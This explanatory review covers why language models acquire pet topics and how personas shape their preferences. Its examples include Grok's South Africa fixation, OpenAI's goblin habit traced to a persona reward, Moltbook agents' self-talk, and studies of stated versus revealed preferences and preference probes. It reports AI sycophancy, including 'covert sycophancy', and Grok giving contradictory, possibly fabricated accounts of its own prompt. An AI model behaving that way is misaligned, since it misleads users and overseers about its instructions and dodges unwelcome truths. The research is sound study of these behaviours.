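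Other details come only from Grok, whose answers contradict each other. When CNBC asked whether its makers had programmed it to promote "white genocide", it answered no. Its other replies included claims that it had been instructed to treat the genocide as real, and a purported copy of the altered text, given to the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci. A model can sometimes reproduce its prompt correctly, because the prompt is part of the text it is continuing, but it can also generate a convincing fake when a user asks a leading question. Platformer rightly warns against trusting Grok on this.

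Without the instruction's exact wording, the cause of the incident is unclear. An instruction to mention South Africa in every reply would fully explain it. But xAI's description also fits an instruction about what to say if someone asked about South Africa. In that case, the model would have kept raising the subject without being asked, much as Llama 3.1 did with the tattoo. The person who edited the prompt may not have expected this.

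Either way, the replies are consistent with text that stays in the prompt. When users told Grok that it was off topic, it apologised and went straight back to South Africa. Apologising would not have removed such an instruction from the prompt. The behaviour also stopped within hours. xAI said it had restored the earlier prompt, promised to publish its prompts, and announced stricter reviews of changes and round-the-clock monitoring.

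Another episode with Grok shows why the prompt shouldn't automatically be blamed. In February 2025, an edit to the prompt briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk and Donald Trump as major spreaders of misinformation, until xAI reversed it. The Decoder reports that in tests that April, Grok still didn't repeat its earlier criticism, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The publication suspects further training or some other control. An ordinary model update could have had the same effect.

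A developer can also create a fixation without a prompt or extra training. In 2024 Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its chatbot in which engineers had amplified the internal features that represent the Golden Gate Bridge. When a user asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Someone who saw only the replies could easily have thought they came from an eccentric persona prompt.

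### A persona habit that outlived its prompt

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a pet topic that nobody had requested. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins in its responses asked colleagues to include them in the investigation of these complaints. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. The words appeared mostly in metaphors. They became much more common with GPT-5.4 in early 2026, and OpenAI investigated again.

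This time the investigators found a connection with a persona. ChatGPT offered several personalities, and the system prompt for the one called Nerdy described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" who was to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The passages that OpenAI published contain no goblins. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The remaining 97.5% of responses contained the other 33.3% of mentions, so the rates per response compare as follows:

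(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 26.7 ÷ 0.342 ≈ 78

On average, responses with the Nerdy persona mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. This may be partly because people who choose a nerdy assistant may also ask more questions about fantasy games, but it would take a great many such questions to produce a ratio that large.

OpenAI then looked at training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers to a task, a reward signal scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. This figure shows how consistent the bias was but not how large, and even a small bias can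 have a large effect if training applies it often enough.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as creature words became more common in training samples with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. For example, if mentions tripled with the prompt, they also roughly tripled without it, though from a much lower starting point. This comparison is the best evidence in the account because it doesn't depend on who chose which personality.

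OpenAI also describes a loop that may have strengthened the habit. The company reused some model-written answers as examples in later training, so goblins from those answers entered the training data. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples that mentioned goblins. It also mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons suspiciously often, though most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

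The sequence of releases comes close to the deletion test. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped, so the prompt had caused a large share of them. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, but its goblin rate was higher than GPT-5.4's without the Nerdy prompt, which no persona prompt can explain. OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so it suppressed the mentions in Codex by adding an instruction against the creatures to the prompt. It also published a command for users who wanted to remove that instruction. For later training, it removed the reward and filtered the data.

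OpenAI investigated its own product and did not report retraining the same model without the reward, which would be the most direct test of its explanation. The explanation still fits the evidence well. It also means that a Codex transcript without the habit is weak evidence that the model lacks it, because one line of the prompt may be suppressing it.

### Why agents on Moltbook talk about themselves

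Several of these causes may be at work at once on Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, where agents often write about their own identity, memory and consciousness. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu et al., 2026) analysed 361,605 posts from the first weeks after the forum's launch in January 2026. Topics about the agents themselves made up 10.4% of all topics but 21.3% of posts. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) used different categories on a larger collection and put 22.5% of the posts and comments it labelled under identity.

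Some of this self-reference is in place, since the forum is for AI agents and has communities for introductions and philosophy. It also varied widely with the subject, unlike Grok's behaviour on 14 May. Dube and colleagues found it in 46.6% of the material on community life but only 1.4% of the material on lifestyle and wellness. But agents also bring themselves up uninvited. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 61% of comments about identity were replies to posts about identity, so if the automatic labels are right, the other 39% appeared under posts on other subjects. Wieczorek (2026), in *How do AI agents talk about science and research?*, examined 357 posts on science and found that discussions often centred on the agents' own memory, learning and self-reflection.

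Persona files are a likely cause. Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, whose default SOUL.md, as reproduced by Wilson and colleagues, opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." It later includes the lines "Each session, you wake up fresh. These files are your memory." According to *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), agents worried about the "void between sessions" and about having an identity built from files. An agent with the default SOUL.md reads almost the same description of itself before it writes anything.

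Dube and colleagues inspected the software that assembles each agent's input and concluded that identity files, instructions and the layout of the context largely determine what agents write. This is plausible because the agents' posts resemble their identity files, but reading the software can't show how much an agent would say about itself with a different file or none.

The thirteen-agent experiment by Wilson and colleagues comes closer to a test, though it counted the communities each agent took part in, not posts about identity. The four agents with custom personas were active in four to nine communities. The nine agents with the default SOUL.md, which differed in their model or operating rules, were active in one to eleven. So the number of communities varied more among agents with the same persona file than among agents with custom personas. Some of that variation is surely chance,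 because each condition had only one agent.

Public profiles have even less connection with what agents do. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched the topic of their bio. In *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, Li, Han and Zhang (2026) found that an agent's description was almost useless for predicting which forums it would join next. A single stray statement affected the replies in the overuse experiment, but a bio may have less effect because it is separate from SOUL.md, which stays on the owner's machine, and may not be in the model's context when the agent writes a post. The descriptions are also very short, with a median of 33 characters. Most posts went to one general community, which every posting example in the platform's instructions used, so an agent with a bio about chess may have discussed chess there.

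Some of the agents' common phrases come from the platform's instructions. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) traces the expression "my human", which appeared in 17.2% of posts before a shutdown in early February, to Moltbook's SKILL.md, which suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today". The file also suggested discussing life as an AI, but only 1.4% of posts matched that suggestion. This count came from a search for particular patterns, so it would miss looser responses, but the platform's explicit suggestions probably produced only a small part of the talk about identity.

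Human owners can tell an agent what to post, and a security hole in the early weeks let people post as any agent. Li tried to estimate human influence from timing. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, so regular posting suggests an agent running by itself, and irregular posting suggests a person stepping in. For each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their mean. Li classed the 15.3% of accounts with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with a ratio above 1 as human-influenced. The account that first posted about consciousness posted irregularly. After the 44-hour shutdown, which forced owners to reconnect their agents, the share of posts about consciousness dropped from 10.2% to 4.0%.

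There are several problems with concluding that people were behind the talk of consciousness:

- Automated accounts can be irregular too. Of the 100 most active long-running agents that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined, 99 had irregular timing, and one of them made 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. No person types like that.
- "My human" fell even more steeply after the shutdown, to 4.4%, and Li attributes that phrase to the platform. A fall therefore can't identify owners as the cause.
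- The account of the restart is inconsistent. In one place human-operated agents return first, and in another the autonomous ones do.
- The first author's timing says little about who wrote the nearly 15,000 later posts and comments on the subject.

Owners very likely staged some of the posts that made headlines, but the agents' steady, everyday self-reference is harder to attribute to them. Owners' profiles are full of words like "founder" and "crypto" and share only about 2% of their vocabulary with their agents' profiles. However, an owner could request a post about consciousness without mentioning the subject in a profile.

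**Model defaults** are the remaining candidate. Models with no persona show preferences between tasks, so a leaning towards certain subjects would not be surprising, and the goblins show that training can leave a pet topic in the weights. Zerhoudi and colleagues argue for this explanation by elimination. They compared activity before and after six changes to Moltbook's instruction files. New limits cut agents' first-day activity by 88%, and daily posts fell 48% after a redesigned checklist told agents not to post merely because time had passed. The agents' identities remained similar through all six changes, so the researchers attribute the similarity to the models.

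But the six changes dealt with things such as posting limits, cryptocurrency spam and how often agents check the site. None concerned identity, so there was no reason for the agents' self-descriptions to change, whatever had produced them. If most agents kept OpenClaw's default SOUL.md throughout, that file would explain why the self-descriptions persisted just as well as the weights would.

Agents might also have picked up the subject from one another. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found little sign of lasting influence. Agents adapted only modestly over time, and direct interaction didn't make them more alike. A short-lived effect is more likely. An agent that has just read a post about memory has that post in its context, and Dube and colleagues think much of the apparent learning on Moltbook is only a response to text in the context. The feed could then spread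 a theme that began in a persona file or with an owner, without any agent developing a lasting interest in it.

Nobody has yet measured how much each source contributes. A fairly simple experiment could do so, with only small changes to the setup that Wilson and colleagues used. Researchers could run several copies of the same model, some with the default SOUL.md, some with a version that leaves out the lines about becoming someone and waking up fresh, and some with an empty file, and then count the posts about identity. Every copy would get the same feed and platform instructions, and no messages from owners, to rule out the main alternative explanations. If the copies with an empty file still wrote about their memory as often as the others, the model would be the most likely source.

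## Stated preferences compared with actual choices

An agent that keeps bringing up its own memory might still write about something else if someone offered it the choice. To find out what a model prefers, researchers have to give it options or ask it directly. The answers fall into three kinds, which often disagree:

- A *stated preference* is what a model says it likes or values. When asked how it feels about putting words in alphabetical order, a model may answer that it is happy to help with anything.
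- A *hypothetical preference* is a pick between options that the model only has to imagine. When asked whether it would rather sort 80 words or write 80 crossword clues, the model names the clues, and the conversation moves on.
- A *revealed preference* is a pick that the model must then carry out. The model gets the same offer, names the clues, and has to write all 80.

Some researchers use "revealed" more loosely. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) use it for answers to 3,000 written moral dilemmas, where the model picks an action but doesn't perform it. For each of 24 models, they ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, once from abstract comparisons and once from the dilemmas.

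A gap between a model's stated preferences and its choices may come partly from the answers researchers allow. When Llama-3.1-405B had to pick a side every time, the correlation between its rankings from abstract questions and from dilemmas was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the abstract questions also allowed "equal preference" or "depends", because weak preferences dropped out. When the dilemmas allowed those answers too, the correlation for many models fell to zero or below, because too few definite choices remained to produce a ranking.

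### How choices become utilities

Suppose a model has chosen between many pairs of tasks. The Bradley–Terry model gives each task a number *u*, its utility, and assumes that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

When two tasks have equal utilities, the probability that the model chooses task A is 0.5, and it approaches 1 as A's utility rises further above the other's. Software then finds the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. Because only differences between utilities matter, they don't show whether the model likes any of the tasks, and a model that would rather do none of them could get the same scores.

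Researchers often convert utilities to Elo points, the scale that chess players use for ratings. One unit of utility is 400 / ln 10, or about 173.7 points. If task A is 600 points ahead of task B:

- u_A − u_B = 600 / 173.7 ≈ 3.45
- exp(−3.45) ≈ 0.032
- P(A over B) = 1 / 1.032 ≈ 0.97

The Thurstonian variant treats each option's utility as normally distributed across occasions, with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing A over B is Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The fit can therefore distinguish an option that a language model ranks erratically from one that it consistently ranks in the middle.

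Both methods give misleading results if a model favours whichever option comes first. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) corrected for this by randomising the order and adding a constant to the utility difference for the advantage of being listed first. When Llama 3.3 70B chose between professional tasks, the constant was 964 Elo points, which means the model would pick the first of two equally attractive tasks about 257 times for every time it picked the second. Without the correction, an experimenter who always listed the same task first would have found a very strong preference for it.

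### What models choose without a persona

Wang and colleagues tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prompts assigned no persona. In each trial, the model named its chosen task on the first line and then had to do it.

In one experiment, models chose between a shorter version of a job and one twice as long. Three kinds of job were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words, writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (crossword clues, metaphors, joke expansions of acronyms). At the same output length, most models chose the shorter version more often for tedious jobs than for creative ones. This difference was larger in more generally capable models. The correlation was clear among the nine models that always reasoned before answering (r = 0.83) and less certain among the nine that didn't (r = 0.58, p = 0.10).

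In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Of the 200 questions, 180 came from the website Quora. The researchers made the other 20 by letting models write freely and having Llama 3.3 70B invent a Quora-style question that each piece could answer. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions, followed by requests to explain a concept. Requests for product recommendations and ethical judgments ranked near the bottom.

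The researchers used a wider set of 514 questions to estimate the effect of single features. A high chance that the honest answer would be unwelcome lowered a question's score by 310 points on average. By the formula above, a model would pick such a question over an otherwise identical one only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this *covert sycophancy*. The name goes a little further than the evidence, because the models were choosing between two questions. The experiment didn't measure whether models dodge an awkward question when a user asks only that one, as users normally do.

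For the third experiment, the models picked professional tasks from GDPval, a benchmark built from real occupations. Scientific and technical work came out on top and real estate at the bottom. (The researchers stopped each reply after 300 tokens to save money, but the models had no way to know this when they chose.)

The models also wrote 400 essays on subjects of their choice. A judge model labelled 84% of them "contemplative", and the most common theme was memory, with 38 essays. Agents on Moltbook also write about memory often, which gives some support to the idea that the habit comes partly from model defaults, although an essay on memory need not be about the model's own memory. When the models had free time with web search and a terminal, their choices had less in common. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw fractals and cellular automata, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy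 news.

The study is good evidence of what models choose when they expect to do the work. It can't show how far those choices differ from hypothetical ones, because it had no matching condition in which the models named a choice without having to carry it out.

### Whether training explains these preferences

Wang and colleagues describe many of these preferences as *emergent*, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. For example, companies want models that will do tedious work, and they earn nothing from a model's preference for writing contemplative essays.

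That is evidence against the preferences being intended, but training can still produce unintended preferences, as it did with OpenAI's goblins. Pre-training data includes an enormous amount of text in which people complain about dull work and write warmly about memory and silence. The researchers acknowledge that they had no base models to compare, so they couldn't tell which preferences existed before post-training.

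Post-training might also produce an aversion to tedious work indirectly, through the risk of error. Temperature conversions have right answers, so each extra item is another chance to make a mistake. If a model gets each item right 99% of the time, it will complete a list of 80 without error about 45% of the time and a list of 160 only about 20% of the time. Rewarding fully correct answers in training could therefore teach a model to choose the shorter list. Creative work carries less of this risk, since a few weak crossword clues don't make the whole set wrong. The experiment matched tedious and creative jobs for length but not for the risk of error. However, this explanation doesn't easily account for the stronger aversion in more capable models, which make fewer mistakes.

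The leisure result is partly circular. When a model writes freely, it produces text that its training made probable, and the researchers designed the questions to elicit such text. One of their examples asks what is so special about fungi, which is effectively a request to explain a concept, and models already preferred such requests. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest that training on human approval made sycophancy covert, in which case training does explain the result on unwelcome truths.

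They also compare the models' "private" preferences to those of individual people. But the models' rankings of question types were very similar, with a median correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models from ten companies. This looks more like the result of similar data and training than individual taste. The dislike of real estate is harder to explain, and the rankings of occupations agreed less closely (0.53).

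### Preferences as incentives

A model may reliably choose one outcome over another without working harder to bring it about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted Thurstonian utilities to seven models' hypothetical choices between outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. The utilities predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting.

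The same models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model wrote one entry for an outcome it ranked highly and another for an outcome it ranked low, and a panel of judge models compared them without seeing the prize. The entry with the preferred prize won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers instead urged the models to do well, the entry written with that encouragement won 76.8% of the time, so the models were able to write better and the judges were able to detect the improvement.

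This result doesn't make the original choices meaningless, since an assistant arguably should write equally well whatever the prize. The prize did have some effect, as entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no sponsor. When the prompt described the model as a "world-class" writer or translator, its entries beat those written as a "skilled" one 61.2% of the time, a larger improvement in quality than the model's own ranking of outcomes produced.

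### Personas that describe a trait

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) measured how a persona affects models' statements and behaviour. They gave 12 instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard questionnaires on the Big Five traits and self-regulation, followed by tasks adapted from psychology.

In the sycophancy task, the model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again preceded by a user's opposing opinion, and was scored on whether it changed its answer. In the risk-taking task, it chose how many of 32 cards to turn over after being told that some would deduct points. The researchers ran the sycophancy task with and without an agreeable persona, and the risk-taking task with and without a self-regulated one.

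They then used logistic regression to test how well each score predicted whether the prompt contained the persona. Raising a score by one standard deviation multiplies the odds that the persona was present by e^β, where β is the score's coefficient. β was about 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness, which multiplies the odds by roughly 52, but about 0.03 for sycophancy, which leaves them almost unchanged. The self-regulated persona raised self-reported self-regulation (β between 2.2 and 2.9) but had no detectable effect on the number of cards.

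Part of the contrast comes from what the researchers asked. They built the personas from trait keywords, so a model with the agreeable persona can score highly on an agreeableness questionnaire just by repeating its prompt. The prompt contains nothing about whether an agreeable character should give up a moral judgment when a user objects, and many kind people wouldn't. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' study, the Skeptic persona, whose prompt covered other people's claims, changed sycophancy more than any of the broad-trait personas did.

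Much the same team used more specific questions in a follow-up, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They asked 11 models about their intentions for a particular task, such as whether they meant to flip cards carefully in a card game. The models answered the questionnaire and did the task in separate conversations, with prompts that gave them 30 personas.

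The characters made self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but didn't make them match behaviour. The correlation between self-reports and behaviour went from −0.07 without the characters to 0.09 with them for sycophancy, and from 0.53 to 0.38 for honesty about the model's own confidence. However, the researchers picked the characters for variety in background, occupation and personality, and most descriptions probably had little bearing on whether to give way to a user.

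### Predictions about role-played characters

Researchers who use role-playing models to simulate people would like to predict the results. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) uses a trust game to test whether a model can do this. The first player has $10 and sends some of it to a second player, who receives triple that amount and decides how much to return.

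Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B each took the role of the first player as 50 invented people, with attributes such as age, education and personality traits. The researchers separately asked each model how such attributes would affect the amount sent, and compared the predicted order with the order in the game. The correlation for openness would be 1 if a model predicted that more open people would send more and then played them that way.

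For questions about dollar amounts, the median correlation across nine attributes was 0.83 for Gemma, 0.50 for the larger Llama and 0.00 for the smaller one. All three models got the order for openness exactly right but partly reversed the order for education. They also greatly overestimated the importance of some attributes. Their predictions of the share of variation in dollar amounts explained by openness were off by more than 50 percentage points.

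These low correlations don't necessarily mean the models were inconsistent. If an attribute hardly affects the amounts, the order of the group averages is largely due to chance, especially with only 50 people divided among several groups. For an attribute with two values, such as citizenship, the correlation can only be 1 or −1. The models also made the predictions without playing a character, so the predictions are beliefs about how certain kinds of people behave rather than preferences the characters stated.

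In a test more relevant to persona prompts, the researchers added the model's own predictions to the role-playing prompt. This raised the correlation from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but lowered it from 0.40 to about zero for Gemma. When the researchers altered the predictions before adding them, the models' play matched the altered predictions poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.40. In games of up to six rounds, most models predicted their own moves less accurately the further ahead the moves were.

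### Personas that state priorities

The results are quite different when a persona specifies which outcomes matter. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) wrote 24 preference profiles in ordinary language and gave them to Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. One profile might describe caring only about one's own earnings, and another caring equally about a partner's earnings and the environment.

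They described each agent by the weights in a utility function. Leaving out a constant scale factor, the value of an outcome is:

U = m · [(1 − a) · own + a · partner] − q · |own − partner| + e · environment

Here *own* and *partner* are the two players' earnings. The weight *m* is the importance of money, *a* is the share of that importance given to the partner's money, *q* is the dislike of inequality (a negative value means a liking for it), and *e* is the importance of the environment. The absolute values of *m*, *q* and *e* add up to 1.

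In an invented example, giving one token to a shared fund costs the player half a token overall and earns the partner 0.8. A player who cares only about its own money (m = 1, a = 0) values this at −0.5 and keeps the token. If it cares equally about both players' money (a = 0.5), the value is 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.15, so it gives. A researcher can estimate the weights from many such choices with different stakes. Abels and colleagues also allowed for short-sighted planning, random mistakes and a habit of repeating the last move, so that they wouldn't mistake poor play for selfishness.

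The researchers estimated the weights once from games and once from 15 economic choice tasks, such as dividing money or paying to retire emission permits. Ten of the tasks were established, and the researchers designed the other five. In the public goods game, giving to a shared fund costs the giver but raises the two players' combined payoff. In the collective-risk game, both players risk a loss if they contribute too little between them. In the common-pool game, they draw on a shared stock that can collapse.

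With no persona, the two sets of weights differed. In the choice tasks, all three models gave their partner's money about as much weight as their own and gave the environment substantial weight. In the games, the weight they gave their partner was close to zero. The difference persisted in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so poor planning can't fully explain it. The word "game" and a running score may have encouraged the models to play to win. Neither setting involved real money, but a model's earlier moves had consequences for it only in the games.

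With personas, the weights mostly followed the profiles in both settings:

| Setting | Correlation between intended and estimated weights | Average environmental weight for the profile that cares only about the environment (target 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Collective-risk game | 0.92 | 0.985 |
| Public goods game | 0.89 | 0.879 |
| Common-pool game | 0.87 | 0.423 |
| Choice tasks | 0.83 | 0.945 |

The correlations are high partly because many profiles are extreme, and finer differences were lost. Profiles meant to give money a weight of one third or one half came out at 0.471 and 0.484 respectively in the games. The low environmental weight in the common-pool game is also ambiguous. Restraint there can protect both the stock and the player's earnings, so it may not show which motive the agent has.

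Even so, these personas clearly changed what the models did, while the agreeable persona in Han and colleagues' study had little effect on behavior. The models here are newer and the tasks are different, but the most likely reason is the content of the prompts. "Care only about the environment" works more like a standing goal than a trait, and in a game that lists the environmental effect of every move, it is close to an instruction about which move to make.

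Telling a model its priorities doesn't always make it follow them, though. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own stated ranking of the 16 values into its system prompt and ran the dilemmas again. A few models' choices moved closer to the ranking, but many moved further away, and the Claude models consistently matched it less well. Getting from a ranking of 16 abstract values to a choice in a particular dilemma takes a lot of reasoning, and the list may be too long to apply.

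### Different wordings for one persona

Abels and colleagues wrote only one version of each profile, so another wording might have given different weights. Han and colleagues tried three versions of the agreeable persona, and the coefficient for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32. The effect at 0.32 is small but statistically significant, so a team that had tried only that version could have reported that an agreeable persona makes models more sycophantic.

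*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* is the most thorough test of this problem, although its personas describe the user, not the model. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) gave seven models six cues to a user's age, gender or ethnicity. Four of the cues were a typical name or an explicit statement, placed in either the system prompt or the user's message. The other two were earlier conversations, one written by a real person and one by a language model. The models then answered questions on subjects such as medical symptoms, salaries and who was at fault in a quarrel.

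Answers under different cues correlated strongly (0.91 to 0.96), but the conclusions about bias varied widely. The researchers found significant differences between groups in 1 of 24 comparisons with names in the system prompt, 20 with explicit statements in the user's message, and 9 with real conversations. On two tasks, the difference between Black and White users reversed direction between conversations and explicit statements.

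These findings are compatible because the correlations mostly reflect differences between questions. Recommended salaries, for example, vary far more between jobs than between users. The correlation between cues on salary questions was above 0.98, even though explicitly mentioning an older age raised the recommendation by up to $5,000. A high correlation between two versions of a prompt is therefore little reassurance to a researcher who wants to measure the persona's effect.

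Wording also matters when the model is given the persona. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compares the advice a model gives in the role of a native speaker of a language with the advice it gives when answering in that language. The researchers worded the role in three ways: "a native speaker", one "who grew up using that language" and one "who currently uses that language". With all three, the model was more inclined to recommend confrontation than when it answered in the language, but the size and statistical significance of the differences varied.

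Researchers can check whether an effect comes from a persona's character or its wording by writing several versions of each persona and reporting how much the result varies among them. If an effect appears under only one version, it may come from a phrase in that version.

### People act against their stated values too

People who call themselves generous don't always give, so a gap between words and choices isn't peculiar to language models. Kocielnik and colleagues cite human research in which broad personality traits seldom correlate with a specific behaviour above about 0.20, while specific intentions correlate at about 0.47. By that standard, an agreeableness questionnaire was never likely to predict much about moral dilemmas. When the researchers asked models about specific intentions and ran the task in the same conversation, the average correlation over three of their four tasks was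 0.40, close to the human figure. (In the fourth, a test of implicit bias, models that stated a stronger intention to be unbiased gave more stereotyped answers.)

The resemblance weakened when the task moved to a new conversation. The correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07, and only two of the 11 models kept a reliable link between statements and behaviour overall. A person brings the same memories and habits to a questionnaire and to a later task. When the models did both in one conversation, the completed questionnaire was part of the text they were continuing, so it could influence their choices much as a persona prompt does. The new conversation no longer contained it.

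People's stated preferences can also differ from their choices because they have trouble putting what they want into words. This was apparently why, in the experiments reported in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people conveyed their preferences to an AI agent better by making choices than by describing them. A model with a persona has the reverse problem, because it starts with the description and has to work out the choices.

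A fair comparison would ask people and models about the same specific act, on a different occasion from the act itself, and let both answer "it depends". It would also measure how consistently each behaves from one occasion to the next. In Kocielnik and colleagues' study, the models' sycophancy in one conversation had almost no correlation with their sycophancy in the other (−0.02), so no single questionnaire score could have predicted both. Human studies also compare different people, whereas the tests without characters compared 54 settings of the same model, such as different sampling temperatures. This is closer to testing one person 54 times, which leaves much less difference in character for a questionnaire to measure.

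The right human comparison for a persona prompt is someone playing a part. None of these studies gave human volunteers the same short description of an agreeable character and then had them answer the questionnaire and the moral dilemmas. Volunteers might well give agreeable answers on the questionnaire and still stand by their moral judgments, because they had no instruction to give way. In that case, the gap that Han and colleagues found would have more to do with thin character descriptions than with language models.

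## What changes inside the model when a persona changes its preferences

A persona prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so it can only change the model's choices through the activations. The model might have a single internal signal for how much it favours a task, which each persona sets differently, or each persona might rely on its own signals. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for a shared signal in two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They found a direction in activation space that tracks a model's preferences when a prompt changes them and partly carries over from one prompted persona to another.

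### Fitting a probe to choices

The researchers drew 6,000 tasks from five public collections, including real ChatGPT requests, competition maths problems and harmful requests. They gave the model two tasks at a time, and it had to name one and complete it. They then fitted a Thurstonian utility for each task from these choices.

They then ran the model on each task by itself and recorded its activations just before the reply began. They fitted a linear probe on 4,000 of the tasks to predict the utilities from these activations, used another 1,000 to set the penalty on large weights, and tested the probe on the last 1,000. At the layers they later used for steering, the probe's scores correlated with the utilities of unseen tasks at 0.87 on Gemma and 0.95 on Qwen. They call the direction given by the probe's weights the *preference vector*.

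A probe can predict a model's choices well without detecting anything like a preference. If Gemma tends to choose maths problems, a probe that merely detects maths will predict many of its choices. Gilg and colleagues therefore fitted a second probe to the same utilities, using the output of a text encoder, a separate model that converts a passage into numbers representing its meaning and has no access to Gemma's or Qwen's activations. The probe on the models' own activations predicted the utilities better, and by a wider margin on topics that the researchers had left out of the fitting.

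*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier research report from the project, gave the encoder's correlation on unseen topics as only 0.35, compared with 0.82 for the probe. A reader pointed out that the encoder had only 22 million parameters. A much larger encoder came close to the 0.63 reached by a probe on the base version of Gemma, so the content of the tasks explains more than the first comparison suggested. Keeping the task the same and changing the prompt is a better way to separate content from preference.

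### Prompts that add an interest

The simplest prompts were sentences such as "You adore cheese" and "You hate cheese". For each task, the researchers measured how much the prompt changed the probe's score and the model's chance of choosing that task. On tasks about the subject in the prompt, the two changes correlated at about 0.95.

That figure slightly overstates the probe's accuracy. Half the prompts expressed a liking and half a dislike, so the changes probably fell into two groups, one up and one down, and a probe that got only the sign right would have a high correlation. The earlier report describes a more demanding test, in which all the utilities were refitted under each prompt. The new utilities had almost no correlation with the default Assistant's (0.11), but the predictions of the probe, which was fitted only on the default Assistant, correlated with them at 0.63.

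A second set of prompts paired a liked subject with a disliked kind of task. A prompt might describe the model as loving cheese and finding maths tedious, and the task would then be a maths problem about cheese. The same problem also appeared under the reverse prompt, which described the model as loving maths and finding cheese boring, so a probe that responded only to the word "cheese" would do badly. Across 48 such conditions, changes in the probe's score correlated with changes in the model's choices at 0.88.

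The third test is the closest to a real persona prompt. Gilg and colleagues wrote ten-sentence biographies and changed only the last sentence, for example from "You are fascinated by TED talks on AI" to one that called those talks painfully dull. They scored 50 tasks under both versions and ranked them by how much the score differed. On Gemma, the task that matched the changed sentence came first in 36 of 40 comparisons. In the earlier report, the count is the same and the matching task came second in the other four, behind a similar task. On Qwen, the matching task came first in 26 of 28 comparisons, and both misses involved the same maths problem.

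Both versions of the biography mention TED talks on AI, so a probe that detected only whether the prompt and task share a topic couldn't produce this result. The probe must be sensitive to whether the character likes the topic. This is good evidence that one sentence about an interest changes more than the wording of the reply, because the change is present in the activations before the model writes anything.

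### Transfer to an evil persona

If personas share a preference signal, a probe fitted on one persona should work on another. Trying the probe on a persona with very different tastes is a harder test, because two personas that like the same tasks will appear to share a signal even if they don't.

The researchers wrote a persona called Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty for its own sake and finds constructive work disgusting. His utilities correlated with the Assistant's at −0.146, so a probe that only reproduced the Assistant's preferences would have shown about the same correlation. The Assistant's probe, applied to Gemma's activations under the Kross prompt, gave predictions that correlated with his utilities at +0.243.

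The change of sign means that the probe was picking up something about Kross's own preferences, but a correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variance in his utilities (0.243² ≈ 0.059). The result also seems to depend on the details of the method, because the correlation for the same character was −0.16 in the earlier report, which used a different token position and set of tasks.

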